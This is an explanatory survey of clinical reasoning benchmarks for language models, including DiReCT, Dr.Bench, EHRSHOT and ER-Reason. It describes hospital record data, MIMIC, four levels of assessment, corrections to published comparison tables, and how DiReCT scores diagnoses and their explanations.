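# Benchmarks of clinical reasoning for language models: what DiReCT, Dr.Bench, EHRSHOT and others cover and leave out

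## What do clinical reasoning benchmarks measure, and what are they made from?

Clinical reasoning benchmarks test how well language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work through medical cases. Each benchmark is a fixed set of cases, tasks and scoring rules, so researchers can compare models on the same material. The cases come mostly from licensing exams, published case reports and hospital records of real patients. Some benchmarks check only whether a model predicted an event such as a long hospital stay, many check whether it named the right disease, and a few compare its reasons with a doctor's. Benchmarks that claim to test clinical reasoning may therefore measure quite different abilities.

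### What a hospital record contains

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital file on a patient, made up of structured data and clinical notes. The structured data consist of laboratory values, vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, medications and diagnosis codes, stored in table columns that a computer can count and compare directly. The notes are free text written by clinicians, and they are usually the only part of the record that explains why a doctor suspected one disease and dropped another.

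An invented patient, a 61-year-old woman, comes to the emergency department (ED) with sudden, sharp chest pain that gets worse when she breathes in. She had a knee replacement three weeks ago. A nurse triages her first, recording her complaint, pain and vital signs (heart rate 112, oxygen saturation 91%) and rating her urgency on a five-level scale, commonly the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). MIMIC's *The triage table*, a guide to one hospital's triage data, lists unstable vital signs among the triggers for level 2, so she would probably get a 2.

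An emergency physician then examines her, orders tests and writes an ED provider note, which ends with her disposition (where she goes next, such as home or a hospital bed). If she stays, the admitting doctor writes a "history and physical", a full account of her medical history and examination. On the ward, the team writes a progress note each day, often in the SOAP format, which stands for subjective (what she reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. Specialists who give advice write consult notes, and radiologists write reports on her scans. When she leaves, a doctor writes the discharge summary, which covers the whole stay from the first complaint to the final diagnoses.

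Diagnosis codes are added last, when trained coders read the signed notes after the stay and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases, chiefly for billing. The hospital can bill up to 39 codes for one stay. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) warn in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that billing departments have little incentive to put them in exact order of importance. Many benchmarks still treat such a code as the true diagnosis.

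The order of these documents matters a great deal for testing. Nobody knows at triage what is wrong with the woman, but the doctor who writes her discharge summary knows that she had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, and that knowledge shapes which details the doctor includes. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier this makes the task. They asked four language models to choose the diagnosis for 1,053 emergency admissions from 50 groups. The models were right 25.4% of the time when given the triage record and the patient's earlier medical history, and 45.3% of the time when given the history in the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses from the texts left the gap almost unchanged. Some of the gap is legitimate, because a doctor also questions the patient on arrival and the triage version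 lacked that conversation, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

### How the emergency department, ward and intensive care unit differ

The intensive care unit (ICU), which treats the sickest patients, produces the densest data because staff monitor each patient closely. The records that Johnson and colleagues describe include frequent vital signs only for time in the ICU, but laboratory results for the whole hospital stay. Ward patients have fewer measurements, but they have daily notes and usually a working diagnosis from the doctors who admitted them.

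In the ED, doctors may have only a complaint, one set of vital signs and whatever old records the hospital holds. For the woman with chest pain, their urgent job is to rule out the conditions that could kill her in the next few hours and to decide whether she can safely go home. Someone else may make the final diagnosis days later. A model that does well on ICU tables or discharge summaries has therefore been tested on a different problem from the one an emergency physician faces.

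### Why so many benchmarks use MIMIC

Hospitals seldom release patient records, partly because they must first remove everything that could identify a patient, which is slow and expensive for free text. The data are also scattered across systems that hospitals built for care and administration rather than research, as Merchant recounts in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*.

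The main exception is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a set of public, de-identified record datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prepare the data with the hospital and release them through PhysioNet, an online repository. Anyone who completes a short course on research with human participants and signs a data use agreement can get access. According to Merchant, more than 15,000 publications cited PhysioNet in one year.

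The current version of MIMIC covers much more than intensive care, despite its name. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) includes 364,627 patients between 2008 and 2022, with 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 ICU stays. Of these patients, 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department.

MIMIC-IV's text is much narrower in scope than its tables. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports, but no other kind of note. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) covers about 425,000 emergency department stays with triage data, vital signs, medications and billing diagnoses, but no physicians' notes. The older MIMIC-III, which covers ICU patients from 2001 to 2012, does include physicians' notes. Anyone building a text benchmark from MIMIC-IV is therefore likely to use discharge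 summaries, which clinicians write after they know the diagnosis.

Heavy use of one source also limits how far results generalise. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which itself uses three MIMIC-IV datasets, includes a table of comparable work in which several other entries also use MIMIC-IV, while MedAlign and EHRSHOT use records from Stanford. These records come from large American academic hospitals, each with its own patients and style of note-writing. The 2023 review *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* criticised tests of clinical language models for relying on "the same handful of data sources". A good score on MIMIC-IV's notes, which come from Boston, is weak evidence of how a model would perform on notes from a rural clinic or another country.

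### What counts as clinical reasoning

Clinical reasoning is the process that leads from a patient's findings to a diagnosis and a plan. Researchers do not agree on a fuller definition. Some use the term for a clinician's thinking, some for performance an examiner can observe, and some for the quality of the resulting decisions.

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adopts an account of clinical reasoning as a cycle of three kinds of inference. A clinician first proposes explanations for the findings (abduction), then works out what each explanation would predict and which tests could tell them apart (deduction), and then weighs the evidence to settle on the likeliest one (induction). For the woman with chest pain, the first step yields a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions ranked by likelihood, which would include a clot in the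 lung, a heart attack, pneumonia and a tear in the aorta. In the second step, the doctor reasons that a clot would show up on a CT scan of the lung arteries and orders one.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the emergency department, emphasizes revising a diagnosis. It follows Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted's model of medical decision-making, in which physicians start with a differential and change the probability of each condition as evidence arrives. On this view, a language model reasons well when it reaches the physician's conclusion through similar steps.

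Both accounts distinguish clinical reasoning from medical knowledge and diagnostic accuracy. Medical knowledge includes knowing that surgery raises the risk of blood clots, but a model may know this and still overlook the knee replacement in a long record. Diagnostic accuracy is reaching the right diagnosis, which a model can do by a lucky guess or because the text reveals the answer. Mehandru and colleagues argue that many benchmarks that claim to test clinical reasoning measure one of these two abilities instead.

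Early medical benchmarks such as MedQA consist of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. The question writer has already chosen the findings that matter, left out most of the clutter of a real record and put the right answer among the options, so a model can often answer by recalling the relevant fact. Language models reached passing or near-expert scores on such exams, but Ren and colleagues found a pronounced gap between those scores and accuracy on decisions taken from real hospital data. The exams also appear to miss a distinct skill, judging how a new finding should change one's belief in a diagnosis. Script concordance tests, a format from medical education, measure this skill. Mehandru and colleagues cite work by Liam McCoy and others in which models did considerably worse on these tests than on standard multiple-choice questions.

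### Four levels of assessment

Clinical reasoning benchmarks fall into four levels according to which part of the model's work they score, and what a benchmark can show depends on its level. At each level, scorers compare the model's output with a reference answer, which may be an event, a diagnosis or a clinician's explanation.

| Level | What the model produces | What scorers compare it with | The woman with chest pain |
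|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome | A prediction of an event or label | What the record shows happened | Will she stay in hospital for more than a week? |
| 2. Answer | A diagnosis or decision | The documented diagnosis or decision | "Pulmonary embolism" earns the mark, whatever led to it |
| 3. Reasons | An answer with an explanation | A clinician's explanation | Credit for citing the recent surgery, the low oxygen and the clot on the scan |
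| 4. Belief changes | A new judgement after each finding | Clinicians' judgements at the same point | After a normal heart tracing, how much less likely is a heart attack? |

Suppose the woman's heart tracing (ECG) is normal apart from the fast rate. A blood test then shows slightly raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. This fits either a heart attack or a large lung clot that is straining the heart. A CT scan then shows the clot. One model treats the troponin as almost proving a heart attack, drops the clot from its list, and adds it back only after the scan makes it obvious. Another keeps both conditions on its list until the scan. The two models get the same mark at level 2 and may also tie at level 3, since the first can write a clear explanation once it has seen the scan. Only level 4 separates them, and the difference matters in practice because the first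 model might never have suggested the scan.

Level 3 scoring catches faults that scorers at level 2 cannot detect. For example, a model might name the clot correctly but cite a swollen leg that nobody recorded, or never mention the surgery.

A higher-level benchmark is not better for every purpose. A hospital planning its beds needs good predictions at level 1 and may not care about the reasons. Lower-level benchmarks are also cheaper to build, since outcomes and billing codes are already in the record, while clinicians have to write out reasons and judgements case by case. A benchmark can also cover more than one level. ER-Reason scores triage, diagnosis and disposition at level 2 and belief changes at level 4, whereas EHRSHOT stays at level 1 and DiReCT reaches level 3.

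### How medical educators divide reasoning into parts

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) adapts methods for grading medical trainees' reasoning to language models. These methods include the Assessment of Reasoning Tool, a guide for judging how a trainee gathers data, sums up the problem and ranks possible diagnoses, and key feature problems, which test only the few decisions that matter most in a case. The rubric has seven domains: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, handling of uncertainty, safety, and communication. Clinicians grade the parts of each domain from 1 to 5 against written descriptions.

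The rubric is most useful for its parts, which show how many separate things can go wrong. The reasoning process alone has four: validity (each step follows from the evidence), coherence (the steps connect), efficiency (few steps are padding) and completeness (no critical step is missing). Diagnostic reasoning begins with problem representation, a short summary of the features that matter. For the chest-pain patient, it might be "61-year-old, three weeks after knee surgery, with sudden pain on breathing and low oxygen". A summary that left out the surgery would probably score a 2, because it omits a defining feature the model already had. After that come the differential diagnosis, the choice of tests and any claims about causes.

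Two of the rules address the problems described above. Raters judge a differential by the information available at the time, so a model that ranked a heart attack first at triage, with the lung clot close behind, should not lose marks because the scan later showed a clot. Raters also score belief updating only when a case presents its evidence in stages. Otherwise they mark that part "not applicable", so a static case cannot reach level 4. Safety is scored differently from the other domains. If a model recommended sending the woman home without further tests, and the case writers had listed that in advance as a critical error, raters would flag it, and good marks elsewhere could not cancel the flag.

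The rubric is so far only a proposal. Its developers have not yet tested whether different raters give the same scores or whether the scores correspond to anything useful in the clinic. Raters may not agree closely, since even trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement with a later version of the Assessment of Reasoning Tool.

In every benchmark at levels 3 and 4, a model's explanation may be plausible without reflecting what produced its answer. Jiang and colleagues use the term "expressed clinical reasoning" because raters see only the text that a model writes. To find out whether the explanation is accurate, a researcher would have to change the evidence and see how the answer changes. For instance, they could delete the knee replacement from the woman's history and check whether a model that had cited it as a main reason becomes less confident that she has a clot.

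## How do the benchmarks compare on patients, notes, setting and reasoning?

The benchmarks with the most patients check only outcomes, while those that check a doctor's reasons or changes of belief mostly have a few hundred cases. This pattern appears across the ten benchmarks that Mehandru and colleagues compare in a table in the ER-Reason paper. Several entries in that table do not match the papers they describe, so the figures need correcting before use.

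Four of the ten benchmarks test how well a model predicts what will happen to a patient, mainly from structured data. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) has 15 such tasks, such as predicting whether someone will need intensive care, based on the coded records of Stanford patients. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) uses frequent measurements from intensive care in Bern, Switzerland. *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses emergency visits in Boston, and *Multimodal Clinical Benchmark for Emergency Care (MC-BEC)* (Chen, Kansal and colleagues, 2023) uses emergency visits at Stanford.

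The other six, including ER-Reason, give the model text to read. For *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), physicians marked the findings in each note that lead to the diagnosis. *DR.BENCH* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2022) has six tasks, ranging from labelling the parts of a progress note to answering exam questions. Members of the same team then ran ProbSum, a 2023 competition to list a patient's current problems from a progress note. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns published case reports into diagnostic questions. For *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023), clinicians described what they would want an assistant to do with a patient's record.

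### The corrected comparison

The figures below come from the benchmarks' own papers, except for two from Mehandru and colleagues. These are the size of ProbSum, which is rounded, and the patient count for HiRID-ICU (33,905), which agrees with the rounded figures in Wornow's and Chen's comparison tables.

| Benchmark | Patients | Notes or cases | Record types | Source hospital | Setting | Level |
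|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiReCT | Not reported | 511 notes | Excerpts from discharge summaries | Beth Israel Deaconess (MIMIC-IV) | Hospital stays | 3 |
| Dr.Bench | Not reported | 760 progress notes in one task; other units in the rest | Progress notes, discharge summaries, medical histories, exam questions | Mostly Beth Israel Deaconess (MIMIC-III) | Mostly ICU patients | 2 at most |
| ProbSum | Not reported | About 1,000 notes | Progress notes | Beth Israel Deaconess (MIMIC-III) | ICU patients | 2 |
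| EHRSHOT | 6,739 | 921,499 visits, no notes | Structured data | Stanford | All departments | 1 |
| HiRID-ICU | About 34,000 | No notes | Vital signs and other ICU measurements | Bern University Hospital | ICU | 1 |
| MedCaseReasoning | Not reported | 14,489 cases, 897 of them for testing | Published case reports | Many, through more than 800 journals | Any | 3 |
| MedAlign | 276 | 37,264 notes; 303 instructions with reference answers | Whole records, both notes and structured data | Stanford | Inpatient and outpatient | 2 |
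| Xie et al. | 216,877 | 448,972 visits, 441,437 of them in the benchmark; no notes | Structured data | Beth Israel Deaconess (MIMIC-IV-ED) | ED | 1 |
| MC-BEC | 63,389 | 102,731 visits | Structured data, heart and breathing traces, radiology reports | Stanford | ED | 1 |
| ER-Reason | 3,437 | 25,174 notes; 194 cases at level 4 | Eight types of note | Unnamed academic centre | ED | 2 and 4 |

The levels are the four from the previous section: outcome, answer, reasons and belief changes. Some of the assignments are debatable. Two of Dr.Bench's tasks, labelling the lines of a note and finding a passage that answers a question, test reading and involve no clinical decision. MedAlign is at level 2 because clinicians marked each response right or wrong, but only 33 of its 983 instructions ask for help with a diagnosis, and about two thirds ask the model to find or summarise something in the record.

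Levels 1 and 2 are hard to tell apart for disposition. Chen and colleagues ask for the likelihood that a patient was admitted, which treats disposition as an outcome to forecast. Mehandru and colleagues ask the model to choose one of ten dispositions after reading the physician's note, which is closer to making the decision. Both groups score the model against what the hospital recorded.

### What the ER-Reason table gets wrong

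Mehandru and colleagues give the size of Dr.Bench as 603 ICU progress notes. In Gao and colleagues' paper, those 603 notes are only the training set for one of six tasks, in which the model labels each line of a note with its SOAP section. That task has another 75 notes for tuning and 82 for testing. A different task uses only practice questions for the licensing exam, with no patient records. Elsewhere in their paper, Mehandru and colleagues correctly describe Dr.Bench as six tasks built from ten datasets.

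The entry for MedAlign is less accurate. It lists the contents as structured data, but Fleming and colleagues report 37,264 notes alongside 334,359 coded entries, and half of the patients have about 100 notes or more. They store each patient's notes and codes together in one marked-up file, which may explain the mistake. The entry makes MedAlign look similar to EHRSHOT, from which Wornow and colleagues removed every note.

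The table lists only radiology reports for MC-BEC. This is correct if the "Note Types" column covers only free text, since MC-BEC contains no other free text. But the column also lists vital signs for two other benchmarks. By that standard, the MC-BEC entry should also include triage information, laboratory results, orders, medications, minute-by-minute vital signs, and continuous heart and breathing traces.

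The table also wrongly lists free-text notes for Xie and colleagues' benchmark, whose source, MIMIC-IV-ED, contains no physicians' notes. Their models received vital signs, age, earlier illnesses, the patient's main complaint and, in one case, diagnosis codes from the previous five years. The complaint is the closest of these to free text, and their summary of the data sorts it into categories such as chest pain or fever. The mistake may have come from the MC-BEC paper, whose comparison table also ticks free-text notes for this benchmark. In the body of that paper, however, Chen and colleagues write that the dataset is tabular, with radiology reports for some patients.

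DiReCT's entry, "Free-text, SOAP-style notes", repeats Wang and colleagues' description. But apart from radiology reports, the only notes in MIMIC-IV are discharge summaries, and every DiReCT note comes with a discharge diagnosis. The notes are therefore almost certainly discharge summaries, from which Wang and colleagues took six sections and deleted anything that gave away the diagnosis. This matters because summaries written at discharge expose DiReCT to the problem of hindsight.

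Two entries in the setting column are also doubtful. Mehandru and colleagues list MedCaseReasoning under outpatient care, but Wu and colleagues did not filter for outpatient cases. They collected open-access case reports, kept those containing the word "differential", and then removed low-quality ones. Mehandru and colleagues also list Dr.Bench under the ICU and ProbSum under the hospital in general, although ProbSum's notes come from the same ICU database as Dr.Bench's progress notes.

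The last column records only whether a benchmark assesses reasoning. Dr.Bench has a yes and ProbSum a no, even though the ProbSum task of listing a patient's problems from a progress note is one of the six tasks in Dr.Bench. DiReCT, MedCaseReasoning and ER-Reason all have a yes, so the column doesn't show the difference between levels 3 and 4.

The paper's main claim still holds after these corrections, since ER-Reason remains the only one of the ten benchmarks that tests emergency care above level 1. Its 25,174 notes look like the largest collection in the original table, but MedAlign has about 12,000 more.

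### Errors in other papers' tables

Chen and colleagues describe EHRSHOT as one of only two existing benchmarks specific to the emergency department. But Wornow and colleagues stress that, unlike MIMIC, it includes patients who never visited an ICU or an emergency department, and none of its 15 tasks is specific to emergency care. Chen and colleagues also write that the EHRSHOT data are not publicly available, whereas Wornow and colleagues release them to researchers who sign a data use agreement. The two papers also give different numbers of visits, 894,000 and 921,499, perhaps because Chen and colleagues used an earlier version.

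This mistake matters to anyone surveying the field because, without EHRSHOT, only two of the nine older benchmarks deal specifically with emergency care, and both test only outcome prediction.

The MedCaseReasoning paper overstates its dataset's novelty. Wu and colleagues compare the dataset with three others and state that existing datasets contain no expert reasoning. But Wang and colleagues had released DiReCT the year before, with physicians' explanations for every note, and they list seven earlier datasets that include explanations of some kind. The two papers also disagree about the diagnostic cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Wu and colleagues count 302 cases without reasoning, and Wang and colleagues count 2,525 with it. Each paper cites a different study that drew on the journal's cases, so both counts may be accurate for the subset each study used.

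### Why the sizes are hard to compare

Benchmark papers report size in patients, visits, notes or questions, depending on which unit suits the benchmark. EHRSHOT has about a tenth as many patients as MC-BEC but nine times as many visits. Its patients average 137 visits each because its records cover every department over years, while those in MC-BEC average fewer than two, all to one emergency department. EHRSHOT is therefore better for studying long histories, and MC-BEC for studying a wide range of emergency patients.

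Splitting notes into pieces further inflates a benchmark's apparent size. Dr.Bench's labelling task has 134,089 labelled lines from 760 progress notes. Lines from the same note resemble each other, so the line count greatly overstates how much independent evidence the task provides. Similarly, EHRSHOT's test set for predicting low blood sugar has 100,568 labels, but they come from 1,970 patients, and only 783 record an abnormal result.

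A benchmark's reported size may also be much larger than the number of cases used for scoring. Fleming and colleagues collected 1,314 instructions, kept 983 after removing near-duplicates, and wrote reference answers for 303. Wu and colleagues test models on 897 of their 14,489 cases and offer most of the rest for training. The belief-updating part of ER-Reason uses 194 cases, about one in twenty of its emergency encounters.

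Even studies that use the same unit from the same database can include different numbers of records. Xie and colleagues kept 441,437 adult visits from MIMIC-IV-ED. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, kept 387,407 encounters. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* kept 160,016. All three studies predict hospital admission, but their scores are not directly comparable because each group applied its own rules for excluding records.

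### Why more patients usually means less reasoning

The effort needed to produce reference answers explains most of the trade-off. At level 1, the answers are already in the record, so Xie and colleagues could label 441,437 visits with a program that looks up whether the patient was admitted, died, went to the ICU or came back within 72 hours.

Nobody can look up a doctor's reasons in this way. Nine physicians annotated the 511 DiReCT notes, marking an average of 8.5 findings per note and explaining how each supports the diagnosis. Three senior doctors then checked the work. For ER-Reason, two emergency physicians separately scored how each new piece of evidence should change the likelihood of a diagnosis, 787 times in all, and a third settled their disagreements. Fleming and colleagues note that just reviewing a patient's record to answer a question can take more than 30 minutes.

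Mehandru and colleagues' results show that scores based on fewer cases are less precise. They scored models' triage ratings on nearly 4,000 encounters, and the 95% confidence interval around a model's accuracy is about 3 percentage points wide. For the final diagnosis in the 194 belief-updating cases, the interval is about 13 points wide, and seven of the eight models fall within 8 points of each other. That part of the benchmark can show that models differ from physicians, but it cannot reliably rank the models.

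MedCaseReasoning is the exception, with 14,489 cases at level 3. Wu and colleagues avoided most of the annotation work because the doctors who published the case reports had already written down their reasons. A language model extracted these reasons from the articles, and four physicians checked a random sample of 100 cases. This method has drawbacks, since doctors tend to publish rare or complicated cases and no physician has checked most of the extracted reasons.

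EHRSHOT shows that a small benchmark is not necessarily deep, since it has far fewer patients than the other three prediction benchmarks and still stops at level 1. It also has few cases of rare diseases, with only 13 patients in the test set who develop coeliac disease. ER-Reason's design seems a sensible compromise, because it scores ordinary decisions on thousands of encounters and uses expensive physician judgements only for a small subset.

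### Two hospitals supply most of the records

Nine of the ten benchmarks use hospital records, and seven of these take all or most of their records from two institutions. Beth Israel Deaconess supplied the records for DiReCT, ProbSum, the Xie benchmark and most of Dr.Bench. Stanford supplied those for EHRSHOT, MedAlign and MC-BEC. The other two are HiRID-ICU, the only one from outside the United States, and ER-Reason, whose hospital is identified only as a large academic medical centre.

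DiReCT, Dr.Bench and ProbSum are not independent tests of a model, because all three depend on notes from one hospital. This dependence is greatest at the deepest levels of reasoning assessment. Among the record-based benchmarks, only DiReCT reaches level 3 and only ER-Reason reaches level 4, so the evidence at each level comes from a single hospital.

Patients at these hospitals also differ from the wider population. Fleming and colleagues found that 16.3% of patients in MedAlign were Asian, compared with 6.3% in the US census, and 5.1% were Black, compared with 13.6%. The data also come from different periods. MIMIC-IV-ED covers 2011 to 2019, while MC-BEC covers September 2020 to September 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic. If a model scored differently on the two, a researcher could not tell whether the hospital, the patients or the pandemic was responsible.

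Newer work still relies largely on these sources. Although they work in Türkiye, Şakiroğlu and Çolak built their November 2026 study on the Boston data. They trained their model on visits from 2008–2016 and tested it on visits from 2017–2019, which shows whether it holds up over time but not whether it would work in another hospital. The fairness study added a second site, Boston Children's Hospital, but it is in the same city.

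## How does DiReCT score a diagnosis and the reasons for it?

DiReCT (Diagnostic Reasoning Dataset for Clinical Notes) scores a model's diagnosis and its reasons separately. It compares the diagnosis with the one the hospital recorded at discharge, and the reasons, finding by finding, with those a physician marked in the same note. When Wang and colleagues tested seven models in 2024, GPT-4 turbo was the strongest overall. It named the right diagnosis for about six patients in ten, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on the strictest measure of its reasons.

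### What the model reads

Each case is an excerpt from one patient's note in MIMIC-IV, with six parts: chief complaint, history of the present illness, past medical history, family history, physical examination and pertinent results. It averages about 1,075 tokens, or perhaps 800 words. The excerpt leaves out the doctor's assessment and plan, along with any other wording that disclosed the discharge diagnosis. Wang and colleagues also dropped the social history, partly because many notes lack it. Doctors usually record smoking and drinking there, and these are relevant to several of the diseases in the benchmark.

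The notes cover 25 disease categories in five specialties: cardiology (184 notes), gastroenterology (103), pulmonology (92), neurology (77) and endocrinology (55). These add up to 511, although an abstract on Wang and colleagues' laboratory website gives 521. Acute coronary syndrome (65 notes) and heart failure (52) make up almost a quarter of the benchmark, while migraine has four notes and hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) has two. An overall score therefore depends heavily on two heart conditions, and a score for migraine alone would be almost meaningless.

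### The guideline graph

The reasons for a diagnosis are hard to score consistently because two doctors can reach the same diagnosis by different reasoning and describe the same finding in different words. DiReCT addresses this by specifying the reasoning steps in advance. One or two specialists in each field turned published guidelines into a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical statements, for each disease category. Physicians filled gaps in the guidelines from their own knowledge.

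The graph contains diagnoses and premises. Diagnoses are conditions at increasing levels of certainty or detail, such as "suspected heart failure" and then "heart failure". Premises are the medical facts behind them, for example that breathlessness is a symptom of heart failure. A supporting edge links a premise to the diagnosis it supports, and a procedural edge links one diagnosis to the next one a doctor would consider. The procedural edges form a tree that starts from a suspicion and branches to the specific discharge diagnoses in the notes. The 25 trees contain 101 diagnoses, of which 65 are endpoints.

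The tree for acute coronary syndrome, in which part of the heart muscle suddenly loses its blood supply, has six diagnoses and three endpoints: two types of heart attack, called STEMI and NSTEMI, and unstable angina. Cardiologists tell these apart with a heart tracing and a troponin test. If the ST segment of the tracing is persistently high, the patient probably has a STEMI. Otherwise, the diagnosis is NSTEMI if troponin is high and unstable angina if it stays normal. In the graph, supporting edges connect premises like these to the diagnoses they establish, and procedural edges lead from the suspected syndrome to the three endpoints. A model that stops at "acute coronary syndrome" has found the right category but gets no credit for the diagnosis.

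The graph for heart failure shows how specific the premises can be. Symptoms, signs and risk factors support only a suspicion. A blood level of a heart hormone above a set threshold (more than 125 pg/mL for NT-proBNP) makes the suspicion strong, and an abnormal ultrasound of the heart confirms it. The endpoint then depends on the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat: below 40%, from 41% to 49%, or above 50%. Read literally, these ranges exclude patients at exactly 40% or 50%, even though ultrasound reports often give round numbers.

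### How the physicians marked a note

The annotators started from the recorded discharge diagnosis, traced the diagnostic tree back to the first suspicion, and looked in the note for findings to support each step. For each finding, they recorded its text from the note, the reason it matters, and the diagnosis in the tree that it supports. Each finding can support only one diagnosis. For example, "thalamic hematoma" (a pool of blood deep in the brain) supports hemorrhagic stroke, while a brief loss of vision in one eye supports only a suspected stroke.

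This procedure makes the reference answers consistent, but it also means they justify a known diagnosis rather than record how a doctor reached it. Every edge to a diagnosis marks supporting evidence, so the annotation has no natural place for evidence against a rival diagnosis. For the woman with chest pain from the first section, a doctor would count the nearly normal heart tracing as a reason to doubt a heart attack, but DiReCT's reference for a clot in the lung would list only the findings that point towards the clot.

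### How the scores work

Diagnostic accuracy is 1 if the model ends at the correct endpoint and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues also report whether the model picked the correct category out of 25. The remaining scores compare the model's list of findings with the physician's.

Suppose a patient had an NSTEMI. The physician marked eight findings and the model lists ten, six of which are also on the physician's list. For three of those six, the model gives a matching reason and attaches the finding to the same diagnosis in the tree as the physician did. The two lists together contain 12 different findings (8 + 10 − 6).

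| Score | How to calculate it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of findings | Shared findings ÷ the model's findings | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 |
| Recall of findings | Shared findings ÷ the physician's findings | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| Completeness of findings | Shared findings ÷ all different findings | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50 |
| Explanation, shared findings only | Full matches ÷ shared findings | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
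| Explanation, all findings | Full matches ÷ all different findings | 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 |

The last score, which this section calls the complete explanation score, is the strictest. For a single note, it equals completeness multiplied by the explanation score for shared findings. A model therefore loses marks for missing the physician's findings, misreading the ones it shares with the physician, or adding extra ones. For example, a model that copied out 40 findings, including all eight of the physician's, would have perfect recall but a completeness of only 0.20.

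A language model, Llama 3 8B, decides whether two findings or two reasons match. Its instructions are fairly strict about reasons. In one of their worked examples, "possible symptom" of high blood pressure does not match a statement that headache is a common symptom of it, presumably because the vaguer version doesn't mention headache. Where the tested model attaches a finding also matters. If the model in the example cited the high troponin but attached it to the suspected syndrome, when the physician had attached it to NSTEMI, it would get credit for the finding but not for the explanation.

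A model can also score low because it cites sound findings that the annotating physician left out. The physician's list is the only standard, so these findings count as mistakes.

### What models scored in 2024

Wang and colleagues' system called the same model in three stages. The model first chose one of the 25 categories, then extracted findings from each of the six parts of the note in turn. Finally, it moved down the category's tree, choosing the next diagnosis at each step and identifying the findings that supported it. The system could not go back, so if the model chose the wrong category at the start, it could not reach the right diagnosis.

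GPT-4 turbo chose the right category for 80% of the notes and the right final diagnosis for 61%, so it made almost as many errors in choosing between closely related conditions as in choosing the category. Wang and colleagues then varied how much outside knowledge the model received.

| What GPT-4 turbo received besides the note | Diagnostic accuracy | Completeness of findings | Complete explanation score |
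|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| The names of the possible final diagnoses | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| The trees of diagnoses | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| The trees and the premises | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Without a list of diseases, GPT-4 turbo named them in its own words, which often differed from the reference wording. Wang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in the top row to this mismatch, so that result does not show that the model was unable to diagnose patients. Giving it the names raised accuracy from 0.07 to 0.64. But a list also makes the question multiple-choice, which is easier, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

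GPT-4 turbo was slightly more accurate with the bare list of names than with the graph. The graph did improve its explanations, partly because of how they are scored. A reason matches only if it attaches the finding to the right step in the tree, and a model that isn't given the tree has to guess the steps. Wang and colleagues accept that supplying the graph shifts the test towards how well a model follows it, but add that the model still has to interpret the note to choose between branches. The trees helped the weaker Llama 3 8B much more, raising its accuracy from 0.07 with the list of names to 0.36.

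The comparison between GPT-4 turbo and Llama 3 70B is the best argument for scoring reasons as well as diagnoses. With the trees, their diagnostic accuracy was almost identical (0.610 and 0.606), but their complete explanation scores were 0.21 and 0.12. Llama 3 70B found slightly more of the physicians' findings but also extracted many others, so only 31% of what it extracted was on the physicians' lists, compared with 49% for GPT-4 turbo.

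GPT-4 turbo did best in neurology, with an accuracy of 0.75, and worst in cardiology and endocrinology, at 0.46 and 0.47. One of its neurology errors is the kind that the explanation scores can catch. The patient had a hemorrhagic stroke, and the note mentioned both a thalamic hematoma and a brief loss of vision in one eye. The model treated the vision loss as the deciding sign of an ischemic stroke, which is caused by a blockage, and gave little weight to the blood in the brain. This error is dangerous because the clot-dissolving drugs used for some ischemic strokes can make a bleed worse.

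The scores also depend on how researchers prompt the model. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 turbo to extract findings from the whole note at once, recall dropped from 0.49 to 0.29, and models that had the right diagnosis typically listed at most four findings. The paper also reports two different complete explanation scores for the same set-up, 0.210 in the main results and 0.199 in the appendix.

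The experiments show that the models' reasons differed from the reference annotations. Wang and colleagues also conclude that there is a large gap between these models and human doctors, but they did not have other doctors do the task and score them in the same way. Two cardiologists working separately on the same note would probably not highlight identical text, so a competent doctor would score below 1, by an unknown amount.

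### The 73 notes with added findings

Some notes did not contain enough evidence for the diagnosis the hospital had recorded. Bacterial pneumonia was a typical case. Confirming it usually takes a culture that grows the bacteria, but in some notes the "sputum culture" section was blank, perhaps because the result never reached the database. In such cases, the annotators made up a plausible finding. In one pneumonia note, they added a line about organisms consistent with *Haemophilus influenzae*, a common cause of the disease.

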